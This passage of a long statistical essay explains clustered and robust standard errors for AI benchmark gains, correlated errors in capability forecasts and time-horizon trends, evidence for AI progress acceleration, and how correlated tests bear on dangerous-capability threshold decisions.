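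Allowing for more dependence surprisingly reduces the standard error from 1.75 to 1.58, but this can happen by chance with so few clusters. The estimated variance can even be negative, in which case Cameron and colleagues suggest using the largest of the one-way standard errors. Their theory requires many clusters in both dimensions, so a cautious analyst would use at least 1.75 here too. The two-way interval in the table is still the widest because, by common convention, its degrees of freedom are based on the smaller number of clusters.

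Two-way clustering works better with large tables. *Framing the Narrative* (2026), a study of political bias in language models, had up to 2,700 fictional people answer each of 116 survey questions, and clustered the standard errors by person and by question. Large effects remained statistically significant after this correction, but several small effects of race and age did not.

Some groupings are nested instead of crossed, as when versions of a model belong to a family and each family belongs to one developer. Cameron and colleagues advise clustering at the highest level in such cases, here the developer. This accounts for errors shared between a developer's model families, but it can leave very few clusters.

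An analyst can also choose clusters that give a convenient answer. *Published Unlearning Numbers Move Per Checkpoint* (2026) audits models that developers had trained to forget some of their data. Each family had 75 models but only three variants of the procedure, each run on five amounts of removed data with five random seeds per amount. For one family, the verdict depended on the choice of clusters. A rule set in advance required the audit to report the wider of two intervals, one clustered by variant and the other by variant and amount of data. An analyst of benchmark gains could adopt a similar rule before computing any intervals.

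### Weights and working models

The robust standard error is valid for any reasonable weights if there are enough clusters, but the weights can change the estimate itself. If coding had nine benchmarks instead of three, still averaging 15 points, the simple average of all the gains would rise from 11.25 to 12.5. Giving each subject equal weight would keep it at 11.25.

To choose weights, the analyst uses a working model, which is a rough guess at how the results vary and correlate. Hedges and colleagues proposed a hierarchical-effects model and a correlated-effects model. In the hierarchical-effects model, true effects are similar within a cluster, but each measurement has its own independent error. This would suit coding benchmarks run on different sets of AI models. In the correlated-effects model, the measurement errors in a cluster correlate, as they would if the same few AI models took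 all the coding tests.

Real benchmark tables often have both features. Pustejovsky and Tipton (2021), in *Meta-analysis with Robust Variance Estimation*, combine them:

**gain = average + cluster effect + benchmark effect + measurement error**

The cluster effects have variance τ², the benchmark effects have variance ω², and the measurement errors have variance s² and correlate at ρ within a cluster. Each gain therefore has variance τ² + ω² + s², and two gains in the same cluster have covariance τ² + ρs². If the covariance is a large share of the variance, extra benchmarks in a cluster add little information, so the model gives each cluster nearly the same total weight. With the variances estimated from the example, the average would be 11.3 even if coding had nine benchmarks.

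The analyst usually has to guess ρ. The robumeta software uses 0.8 by default, while Pustejovsky and Tipton assumed 0.6 in an analysis of alcohol programmes and then tried other values. They recommend choosing the working model before seeing how it affects the results. The analyst then estimates the coefficients as if the model were true, and computes robust standard errors in case it is wrong. If the guess is bad, the estimate is less precise but the error bar is still valid.

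Which average is relevant depends on the question, not on the working model. Someone who wants the average gain on the benchmarks people currently use might prefer 12.5, even though it gives coding half the weight. For a claim about progress across subjects, 11.3 is better.

### When there are few clusters

In simulations by Hedges and colleagues, the method could be accurate with as few as 20 to 40 studies. Fisher and Tipton cite later simulations in which 10 studies were enough to estimate an average, but estimating the effects of predictors took more than 40. With fewer studies, the standard errors tend to be too small. Few benchmark tables have 40 separate subjects, and none has 40 frontier developers.

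Uneven clusters make the problem worse. Suppose coding has nine benchmarks and the analyst uses the simple average, 12.5. Coding then makes up half the results, so it pulls the average towards itself and its residuals look too small. The factor m/(m − p) adjusts every cluster equally, which is too little for coding. Tipton (2015), in *Small sample adjustments for robust variance estimation with meta-regression*, developed corrections that adjust each cluster according to its influence and recalculate the degrees of freedom.

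| Method | Standard error | Degrees of freedom | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original correction | 1.86 | 3 | ±5.9 |
| Tipton's corrections | 2.09 | 2.3 | ±8.0 |

When all four subjects have three benchmarks, the two methods give the same standard error, 1.75, and the same degrees of freedom, 3. But Fisher and Tipton consider the approximation behind Tipton's degrees of freedom reliable only when there are more than 4. The interval from 5.7 to 16.8 would be exact if the subject means came from a normal distribution with one common variance, but four means are far too few to check this.

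The wild cluster bootstrap is an alternative that relies less on the t distribution. To test whether the average gain is zero, the analyst calculates residuals assuming it is, then randomly picks clusters, reverses the signs of all their residuals, and recalculates the t statistic. The analyst repeats this thousands of times, and the p-value is the share of repetitions with a t statistic at least as extreme as the original. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) used this method with 22 clusters of tasks. The p-value rose from 0.0002 to 0.0018, which didn't change the conclusion.

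Four clusters allow only 16 combinations of signs. Every subject in the example gained, so the real result and the one with every sign reversed are the most extreme of the 16, and the p-value is 2/16, or 0.125. The t test gives 0.008 for the same data. This form of the bootstrap needs at least six clusters to produce a p-value below 0.05. Variants that use more than two multipliers can produce smaller p-values with four clusters, but they don't add information to the data.

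Comparisons between AI models have the same problem. GYROval treats models as clusters and warns that with 11 to 20 of them, a test meant to have a 5% false positive rate actually has a rate of 8–12%. It cites a rule of thumb that about 50 clusters are needed.

### Related questions within one benchmark

Each yearly gain also has its own measurement error, because a benchmark contains a limited number of questions. Those questions may be clustered too. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) applied clustered standard errors to the results of Anthropic's models on three benchmarks.

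| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Clustered error ÷ ordinary error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 passages | 3.05 |
| MGSM (arithmetic) | 2,500 | 250 problems in ten languages | 1.88 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 1.10 |

Squaring the last column gives the design effect, a term from survey statistics for the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance. MGSM's design effect is about 3.5, so its 2,500 questions are equivalent to about 700 independent ones. For clusters of equal size B with internal correlation ρ, *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (2026) gives the design effect as 1 + ρ(B − 1), the denominator of the effective-number formula.

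For MGSM, this implies a correlation of about 0.28 between a model's results on two translations of the same problem. Reading benchmarks with the same structure can differ greatly. The effective number of independent questions is only about a ninth of the actual number for DROP, but more than four-fifths for RACE-H.

Accounting for clustering doesn't always change the conclusion. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) compares models on research ideas, using 200 groups of six comparisons, with each group sharing background literature. Resampling whole groups instead of single comparisons made the intervals 11–27% wider, but all 10,000 resamples gave the same ranking.

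A clustered standard error also needs enough clusters of questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated small benchmarks with related questions. Of the intervals they compared, only the one from a Bayesian model that included the clusters performed well. When nobody knows which questions are related, an analyst can estimate the groups from the text. Llewellyn and Gray, in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, did this by grouping prompts with similar meanings, which reduced the average error of their estimates by 4–73% on tests of resistance to harmful prompts. Grouping by text can miss related questions, though, because differently worded questions can share a faulty grader.

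A gain is the difference between two models' scores, usually on the same questions. Comparing the models question by question removes much of the uncertainty about how hard the questions are. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of HumanEval, which has 164 problems. For two models scoring near 50%, this comparison lowers the standard error of the difference from about 6 points to about 4. Also averaging several answers to each question lowers it to 1–2 points, because much of the remaining noise comes from models answering the same question differently from one attempt to the next.

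Wang also offers a rule of thumb for models with similar scores that answer each of N questions once. If p is the proportion of questions a model gets right, the standard error of the difference is about √[p(1 − p)/N]. On SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks, this is about 1.9 points for models near 77%, so Claude Sonnet 4.5's one-point lead over Gemini 3 Pro was about half a standard error. The 1.9 figure may be too small, because the tasks come from just 12 software projects and Wang leaves out the correction for clustered questions.

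Curves that track the best score are also biased upward, because the model in first place tends to have been lucky. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate this bias by repeatedly resampling the tasks and ranking all the models again. They keep every model's result on a task together, which preserves the correlation between models. In their copy of the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, luck added about 0.9 points to the leading score of 79.2%, and 13 of the 173 models were in the top tier. The record rose 13 times during 2025, seven of them by less than 0.9 points.

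The year's progress could still be real. If luck inflates the leading score by about the same amount at the start and end of the year, it cancels from the yearly gain. Luck is a bigger problem for anyone who treats each new record as separate evidence of progress. Xu and colleagues' main theory assumes that tasks are independent, but they report that the score adjustments changed little when they resampled SWE-bench tasks in ways that allow for dependence.

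### Combining several benchmarks

Good error bars on each benchmark don't guarantee a good error bar on their average. Wang suggests combining benchmarks through their z-scores, each of which is the difference between two models' scores divided by the standard error of that difference. With equal weights, the combined value is the sum of the z-scores divided by the square root of the number of benchmarks. Twenty benchmarks with z = 1 each give 20/√20, or about 4.5, which looks conclusive.

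That calculation assumes independent errors. If the errors correlate at 0.3, the twenty benchmarks provide as much evidence as 3.0 independent ones, and the combined value falls to √3.0, or 1.7, which is below the usual threshold of 1.96. Errors from the choice of questions are probably almost independent when benchmarks use different questions, so 4.5 is reasonable evidence that one model is better at these kinds of tests. It is weaker evidence that the model is better in general, because a favourable harness or training aimed at the tests could have raised all twenty scores.

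No published study seems to have applied the estimator of Hedges and colleagues to a panel of AI benchmark gains. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) uses robust variance estimation, but on data from experiments on people working with AI. It groups results by experiment and, as a check, by paper.

The closest study of benchmarks is *Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026), which collected developers' scores for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks and grouped benchmarks with shared question sources into families. Ranking models with all the benchmarks instead of a selected ten improved the rank correlation on 50 held-out benchmarks by 0.035, with a 95% interval from 0.018 to 0.052 based on 29 families.

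Grouping by question source is sensible, and an analyst of yearly gains could do the same. But the scores in every family come from the same AI models, so an error in one model's training or testing can affect all 29 families. Lin and Lin's interval describes how the improvement varies between families of benchmarks, and a different set of models could give a different improvement.

### When something moves every cluster

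Robust variance estimation allows any correlation within a cluster but assumes none between clusters. Pustejovsky and Tipton state this assumption explicitly for studies. The assumption is often reasonable for medical trials in different countries, but much less so for benchmarks, which are run on the same models and share causes of progress such as compute.

Suppose a surge in chip supply had added 4 points to every gain in the original example. The subject means would be 19, 14, 17 and 11, and the average would be 15.25. Every residual would be the same as before, so we couldn't detect the surge from the year's residuals, and the standard error would still be 1.75. The interval would move up by 4 points, to between 9.7 and 20.8, but its width would stay the same.

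If such shocks vary from year to year with standard deviation σ, the correct standard error for the long-run average gain is

**√(robust variance + σ²)**

This table gives it for the original four subjects and for 40 subjects that vary to the same extent.

| Standard deviation of the common shock | 4 subjects | 40 subjects |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.75 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 2.02 | 1.14 |
| 3 | 3.47 | 3.05 |
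| 5 | 5.30 | 5.03 |

On average, the robust method would give the figures in the top row whatever the size of the shock. With 3-point shocks, its 95% interval would contain the long-run gain about 79% of the time with four subjects and about 28% with 40. Adding subjects narrows the interval but doesn't reduce the shared error, much as adding coding benchmarks would narrow the ECI's published intervals.

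Scores on real benchmarks are correlated across subjects. Zhu found that release date explains about half the variance in models' scores on the largest factor. Steady growth could continue, so a trend alone isn't a shock, but much of the correlation in Krakauer's data remained after detrending. Differences in model size contribute to that correlation, so we can't convert it directly into a value of σ.

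Whether the shock belongs in the error bar depends on the claim. For a claim about how much these kinds of scores rose last year, the 4 extra points are part of the rise, and 1.75 is a fair standard error. For a claim about the usual yearly gain, or next year's, the error bar has to include the shock. If the claim is about ability rather than scores, shared errors such as contamination are a problem even for last year's gain.

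The estimated effect of a predictor is often less sensitive to a shared shock. Adding 4 points to every gain leaves the difference between computer-graded benchmarks and the others at 5.5 points, with the same standard error. But the difference does change if the shock affects one group more. For example, a new reinforcement learning method might work best on tasks with answers a computer can check. The extra gain on those tasks would then look like a lasting difference between the two kinds of benchmark.

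Estimating the shock requires data from several years. The analyst can cluster by year as well as by subject, so that results from the same year no longer count as independent. Clustering by year alone would miss the differences between subjects, for the same reason clustering by developer did.

Even two-way clustering works poorly with such short histories. Five years of gains make only five clusters by year, and a three-year investment boom makes the gains in those years dependent on one another. Analysts with only one or two years of data can't estimate σ at all. Their best option is to report the interval for several assumed values of σ, as in the table, and explain which causes each value is meant to cover.

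## Carrying the result into capability forecasts

Forecasters often predict an AI capability by extending several benchmark curves to a chosen level and averaging the dates at which they reach it. Suppose ten benchmarks each give a date with a standard deviation of 12 months. If their errors are independent, the average has a standard deviation of 12/√10, or 3.8 months. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.8, the standard deviation of the average is 12 × √[(1 + 9 × 0.8)/10], or 10.9 months.

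| Correlation between errors | Standard deviation of the average | 95% interval | Chance of being more than a year off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.8 months | ±7 months | 0.2% |
| 0.3 | 7.3 months | ±14 months | 10% |
| 0.5 | 8.9 months | ±17 months | 18% |
| 0.8 | 10.9 months | ±21 months | 27% |

A single benchmark would have given an interval of ±24 months, so at a correlation of 0.8 the other nine hardly help.

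The simplest way to build this into a forecast is to simulate the shared error separately. If each projection's error has a standard deviation of 12 months and the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the shared part has a standard deviation of 10.7 months and the independent part 5.4 months. In each run, the forecaster draws one shared shift for all ten dates, then adds a separate shift to each. Drawing ten independent shifts with a standard deviation of 12 months instead would make the average look far too certain.

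A forecaster can use the same correlation to interpret early results. If the first benchmark reaches its level 12 months ahead of the projection, the best guess for each of the other nine becomes 0.8 × 12, or 9.6, months earlier. A forecaster who revises only the first projection will probably find that the other nine were also too late.

The correlation of 0.8 is an assumption. An analyst can estimate it by making the same projections from the data available at several past dates and comparing the errors. But AI benchmarks have a short history, and a single event, such as the arrival of reasoning models, can dominate all the errors from one period.

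### Successive models are not independent points

Trend lines have a similar problem. An ordinary regression assumes that each model's distance above or below the line is unrelated to the previous model's. But developers reuse data, code and sometimes the same pretrained model, so the successor to an above-trend model tends to be above trend too.

Suppose an index rises for five years, with one new model a month. In one case, the models' deviations from a fixed line are independent, with a standard deviation of 4 points. In the other, each model builds on the last, so deviations accumulate, and each year's growth has a standard deviation of 4 points. A forecast for a model three years ahead has a standard error of 4.5 points if the deviations are independent and 8.8 if they accumulate. Four times as many models would reduce the standard error to 4.1 in the independent case but leave it at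 8.8 in the other, because the estimated growth rate would still depend only on the first and last models.

METR's assessment of Anthropic graphs the AECI of public and internal models, and some of the points are even closer to being duplicates. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) points out that two of the internal models share dates with public ones, and infers that each pair is two versions of one pretrained model. The scores within each pair differ by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the recent pace.

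Plotting a value for every day doesn't add independent evidence. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses daily series as a check, either carrying the best score forward until a new record or drawing a line between records. This prevents a period with many releases from counting more than others, but a hundred days with the same record-holder still reflect only one model. Epoch AI partly accounts for this by testing what happens when it removes whole blocks of consecutive days.

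### Predicting one benchmark from others

Forecasters can also make use of the correlation between benchmarks. Ruan and colleagues used the three components they had found in standard benchmarks to predict scores on other tests:

**predicted score = logistic(weighted sum of the three components + constant)**

"Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance" fitted the weights in its formula on weaker models and predicted the scores of stronger ones. For tasks on which ability seems to appear suddenly, such as three-digit subtraction and unscrambling words, it usually fitted the weights on 47 models with no more training compute than Llama 2 7B and tested the formula on 30 models with more. The formula predicted the held-out scores much better than training compute did. The paper also published predictions for future models in May 2024 and checked them that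 September on 20 new models, including Llama 3.1 405B. It reports that the predictions for these tasks held up well.

The same method predicted GPT-4's results on two agent benchmarks from its scores on ordinary tests, although every model used in the fit was much weaker. Programming scores had a large weight in both cases. But the held-out models were only GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one benchmark, and only GPT-4 on the other. That is too few to estimate the formula's typical error, though a test this small can still reveal a bad formula.

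Ho and colleagues' capability estimate explains 85% of the variance in the logarithm of METR's time horizon, so the typical remaining error is √0.15, or 39%, of the spread between models. If that spread is three doublings, the typical error is about 1.2 doublings, or a factor of 2.2. Predictions from SWE-bench Verified alone were less accurate than predicting the average horizon for every model, although METR's tasks are also mostly software.

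None of this forecasts the future by itself, because the formula needs a capability number for a model that doesn't exist yet. Ho and colleagues got one by extending a straight line. Capability had been rising by 0.55 units a year on their original scale, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67, and they converted it with

**time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × capability − 4.58)**

The forecast for October 2028 is a time horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. The top of that interval is 11.5 times the bottom. Uncertainty about the slope alone would produce a ratio of e^(3.69 × 3 × 0.22), or 11.4, over three years, so it accounts for almost all of the interval. The interval leaves out errors in the conversion formula and the possibility that the trend changes, which would affect every benchmark in the index.

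So far the forecast has done well. GPT-5, the best model when the forecast was made, had a capability of 2.65. Adding 13 months of growth gives a time horizon of about 27 hours for November 2026, or 18 to 44 hours using the ends of the slope interval. That month, METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. The exact match is luck, since METR had added new and harder tasks in the meantime.

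Ho and colleagues also extended the trend as it stood in September 2024. This earlier forecast did less well, slightly underestimating the following year's capabilities. They chose that date to make the test as unfavourable as possible. Every later record in their data came from a reasoning model, so one change in training methods would have caused all the misses.

### From benchmarks to real work

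Predictions get worse as the target becomes less like a benchmark. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that top the institute's index, met the standard it expects of an employee.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from the ECI with figures OpenAI and Google have published on their own AI use. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If both kinds of horizon doubled every 3.6 months, a 33-fold difference would mean that the internal horizons trailed the extrapolated ones by about 18 months. Naam argues that the difference is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the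 extrapolated horizons did.

These comparisons show that converting the benchmark trend into a forecast about research inside a company can introduce a very large error. Every forecast that uses this conversion would share the error, so averaging horizon forecasts from ten benchmarks would leave it unchanged. The comparisons don't show that the benchmark trend itself is wrong, since research inside a company is messier than METR's tasks.

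Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, Kinniment and colleagues find that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, so forecasts for such work need their own trend rather than the one for software.

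### How well anyone knows the doubling time

METR estimates a time horizon by timing people on a set of tasks, then fitting a curve to a model's successes and failures:

**chance of success = logistic[slope × (log time horizon − log human time)]**

Estimates of the horizon's growth rate have risen repeatedly. The earlier figures below come from Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025).

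| Source | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | Long-run average | 210 days | 3.3-fold |
| Greenblatt | 2024 | 185 days | 3.9-fold |
| Greenblatt | 2025, up to August | 135 days | 6.5-fold |
| Kinniment and colleagues | November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

The forecast depends heavily on the choice of row. Going from 27 hours to a working month of 167 hours requires 2.6 doublings, which would take about 9 months at the newest rate and 18 months at the long-run rate.

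*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), tested how errors in the human times affect these results. METR treats each task's human time as exact, even when it comes from only a few people or is an estimate. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if all the human times were wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another, every model's time horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3.

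A shared error of that kind doesn't affect the doubling time, because it multiplies old and new horizons equally, but it does shift a forecast of when models will reach a given horizon. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so it moves the date by about four months. ErnestScribbler also notes that if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, the measured times on those tasks would be too short, which could change the doubling time. The public data can't be used to test whether this happened.

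Multiplying the time a task takes humans by the same factor may not always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that it does. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rose steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Progress through the easier range will look unusually fast on METR's graph, and a forecaster who includes that range in the trend may overestimate later progress.

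### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Several curves seem to show acceleration at once, so the claimed acceleration is a good test of how much independent evidence they provide. Epoch AI examined the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML. It fitted eight kinds of curve to each, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date. It then refitted them using only early data and compared their predictions for the following six months.

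The first three measures sped up. Two straight lines described them best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with the reasoning models starting higher and improving two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves fit nearly as well on each measure, so Epoch AI can't say what the growth rate is now. The two-line fit also relies on hindsight, because forecasters in early 2024 didn't know that reasoning models would become a separate group.

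WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests this setup is unlike the tasks developers have used for reinforcement learning. WeirdML also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change in slope might not show up in its data.

Three of the four measures show acceleration, but they overlap, so they provide less evidence than three independent measures would. The mathematics index includes FrontierMath, which is also part of the ECI. METR's tasks are mostly software, and the ECI includes software benchmarks too. Mathematics and programming dominate because developers have concentrated on them and because few other fields have tests that cover models from several years, which an analysis of trends needs. Developers have focused on these fields partly because a computer can check the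 answers, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI warns that the acceleration may be less general than its headline result suggests.

In 2025, METR compared time horizons on nine benchmarks in fields including competition mathematics, computer use and self-driving cars. Horizons were growing in most fields, but at different rates, and they were far shorter for operating a computer from its screen than for software.

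### Do the ECI and time horizons corroborate each other?

Time horizons aren't an input to the ECI, and people timed METR's tasks separately. If the ECI had sped up only because of an error in fitting its benchmarks together, we would have little reason to expect time horizons to speed up as well. To that extent, the two measures support each other.

The benchmarks test largely the same models, from the same few developers, who adopted the same training methods. The benchmarks also lean toward the same kinds of work, and their designers may have favored tasks that reasoning models do well. Agreement among their curves is therefore good evidence that progress sped up on mathematics and software tasks with checkable answers, but weak evidence about other work. As evidence that progress can speed up again, the curves together count as about one observation.

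Ho and colleagues used simulated data to test a method for detecting accelerations. When nothing had changed, the method reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that progress has sped up, and the method would detect a real acceleration 90% of the time. If the method reports an acceleration, the analyst's estimate should rise from 20% to about 37%.

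| Evidence | Chance that progress has sped up |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| One index shows an acceleration | 37% |
| Two indices do, with independent false alarms | 58% |
| Two indices do, but always err together | 37% |

The ECI and time horizons lie somewhere between the last two rows. In the real data, Ho and colleagues found that capability rose 1.95 times as fast after April 2024 as before, just short of the twofold increase they required for a detection. The evidence for a real acceleration is now much stronger than this method could provide, because the faster trend has continued for more than two years.

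A forecaster should also avoid converting an ECI score into a time horizon and then citing both. The converted horizon contains no information beyond the ECI score and the conversion formula.

### One company's acceleration

The frontier curve tracks the best model from any developer, so a change at a single company can change its slope. nostalgebraist concludes that the ECI's acceleration in 2024 was OpenAI's, because Anthropic accelerated more than a year later. OpenAI's models overtook the others and led for a while, so the industry's trend nearly matched OpenAI's. Anthropic's slope was slightly steeper than OpenAI's both before the two companies accelerated and after both had done so, which let Anthropic catch up and take the lead.

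In this invented example, company A's yearly gain doubles from 7 points to 14 after year 2, and company B's doubles from 8 points to 16 after year 3.

| Year | Company A | Company B | Frontier | Frontier's yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | |
| 1 | 107 | 108 | 108 | 8 |
| 2 | 114 | 116 | 116 | 8 |
| 3 | 128 | 124 | 128 | 12 |
| 4 | 142 | 140 | 142 | 14 |
| 5 | 156 | 156 | 156 | 14 |
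| 6 | 170 | 172 | 172 | 16 |

Both companies double their pace, but the frontier's pace doubles only once, from 8 points a year to 16. Someone who saw A's acceleration in the frontier and then B's in B's own results might expect the frontier's pace to quadruple. nostalgebraist makes the same point about the real curves, where the frontier is not moving four times as fast as it used to.

The 2024 acceleration is therefore closer to evidence about one company than about the whole industry, no matter how many benchmarks show it. Different companies can also lead in different fields, as OpenAI did in mathematics and Anthropic in software in September 2026, so a change at either company could alter the frontier's rate of progress in one field without affecting the other.

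### What caused Anthropic's later acceleration?

METR explains the second change differently from nostalgebraist, who credits reinforcement learning. Its assessment found that Anthropic's AECI had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the year before. Cotra (2026) reports in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that METR thinks the pace may have picked up at first for a mixture of reasons, but that AI automation is probably most of the reason it is still fast. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence for the cause. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

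The two explanations are compatible on how the acceleration began, but they differ on what would have happened next if AI had not been doing research. If large-scale reinforcement learning makes a company's line permanently steeper, as OpenAI's results since 2024 might suggest, that is enough to explain Anthropic's line. If the gains from reinforcement learning would normally have faded, something else must have replaced them.

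Cotra estimates how much AI would have to help for METR's explanation to hold. Capability depends on training compute as well as better methods, so methods have to improve two to three times as fast to double its pace. Finding better methods depends on researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that two-to-three-fold increase, or 4 to 9 times. Cotra raises this to about 10 because each further improvement is harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

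That agreement gives METR's explanation some support, but Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain. Staff reports are also weak evidence, because people can easily misjudge how much a tool speeds them up. Colleagues who use the same tools and discuss them together are likely to misjudge in the same direction.

A third possibility is that part of the acceleration was a single jump. dprkay redrew the graph and found that the data also fit a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. METR had ruled out a jump with no change in slope, but not this combination. Including the jump makes little difference to next year's forecast. If the old pace was 15 points a year, the predicted gain is about 28 points without the jump and 24 with it. The jump matters more for identifying the cause, because it leaves less acceleration for AI automation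 to explain.

Results from other companies would be more informative than more benchmarks at Anthropic. If AI automation is the main cause of Anthropic's further acceleration, OpenAI and Google DeepMind should see one too, unless they use their similarly strong coding agents less effectively. If the main cause is that Anthropic scaled up reinforcement learning late, companies that did so earlier should continue on their existing trends.

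Evidence from outside the benchmarks would help too, because its errors have different sources. In an earlier analysis of whether Mythos broke the trend, *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd also looked at revenue, researchers' productivity and the price of computing power. Todd concluded that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, though probably not enough for a large acceleration. Revenue was speeding up, but only because of Anthropic. A company catching up can therefore bend the industry's revenue curve as well as its benchmark curve.

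### When many forecasts miss together

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* scored 18 months of AI forecasts. Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, and the public missed by the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little progress, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who had been more bullish than most, predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September.

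The low forecasts shared most of their assumptions, so each additional one adds little evidence of bias. If ten well-calibrated forecasts had independent errors, all ten would miss in the same direction about one time in 500. If their errors had a correlation of 0.8, they would do so about 46% of the time, and the ten misses would provide about as much evidence as 1.2 independent ones. The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annual revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Even this miss isn't fully independent of the misses on capabilities, because better models give customers an obvious reason to spend more.

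The ranking of the groups has the same weakness. Company leaders expected the most progress and superforecasters some of the least, so the leaders would come out ahead on nearly every question in a period of fast progress, whether they knew more or were just more optimistic. To distinguish skill from optimism, we would need a period of slower progress than expected, or questions on which the leaders expected less progress than the other groups did.

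Some recent forecasts have erred in the other direction, by overestimating progress. Greenblatt thought there were fairly good arguments that time horizons might reach 8 hours by August 2025. Progress that year was only somewhat faster than before, with no very large jump.

Correlation explains why the misses came together but not why they were so large, so it doesn't excuse the forecasters. A forecaster who knows that one surprise could move every benchmark should give wide intervals on all of them, since an interval that is too narrow on one question will then be too narrow on many. The shared cause was also visible in advance. Reasoning models had been public for about half a year when the 18 months began, and the ECI had already been rising faster. The shared error was worse for anyone who relied on the forecasts than independent errors would have been, because there was no overestimate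 elsewhere to offset it.

Judging a forecast before its deadline can add another error. In January 2026, Cotra predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% interval from about 15 to 40 hours. Weeks later, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, up from about 5 for its predecessor. Cotra then wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the forecasts already seemed much too conservative. But METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test it. By November, METR's highest estimate was 27 hours, close to Cotra's original median, though METR had changed the tasks.

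Scoring forecasts is fairer when the questions are grouped by what could make them all wrong together, such as a new training method or a shortage of chips, and when they cover several separate periods. Forecasters can also state how they expect their errors to be related. Someone who predicts ten benchmark scores could add the probability that at least eight will exceed their median forecasts. That probability is about 5% if the errors are independent and several times higher if their correlation is 0.8, so the answer shows whether the forecaster has allowed for a shared surprise.

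## Judging dangerous-capability thresholds with correlated tests

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. Some developers set their thresholds in advance and publish them, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Anthropic's policy, for example, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use known weapons. It reaches the higher one if it can significantly help expert teams create new weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. A model crosses another threshold, for AI research, if it could replace all of the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or if AI compresses two years of AI progress into one.

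No single test directly measures whether a model has crossed a dangerous-capability threshold. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a system card is a developer's report on a model's tests and risks), Anthropic says it combines automated tests, red teaming, uplift trials and assessments by outside organisations. In red teaming, experts probe the model for dangerous help. Uplift trials measure how much better people do with the model than without it. A company officer then makes the final decision. How much several results should affect that decision depends on whether they could all be wrong for the same reason.

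### Combining test results

Suppose a test gives a positive result for 80% of models above a threshold and 20% of models below it. A positive result is then four times as likely from a dangerous model as from a safe one. This number is the likelihood ratio, and it updates the odds:

**odds after the test = odds before × likelihood ratio**

An analyst who starts with a 10% chance of danger has odds of 1 to 9. If three such tests are all positive and their errors are independent, their likelihood ratios of 4 multiply to 64, and the odds become 64 to 9, or 88%. If the three tests repeat one another, the second and third add nothing, and the odds are only 4 to 9, or 31%.

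Most real cases lie in between. Suppose that with probability c, something the tests share gives all three the same result, and that otherwise they err independently. The errors of any two tests then have correlation c. The probability of three positive results is 0.8c + 0.512(1 − c) for a dangerous model and 0.2c + 0.008(1 − c) for a safe one.

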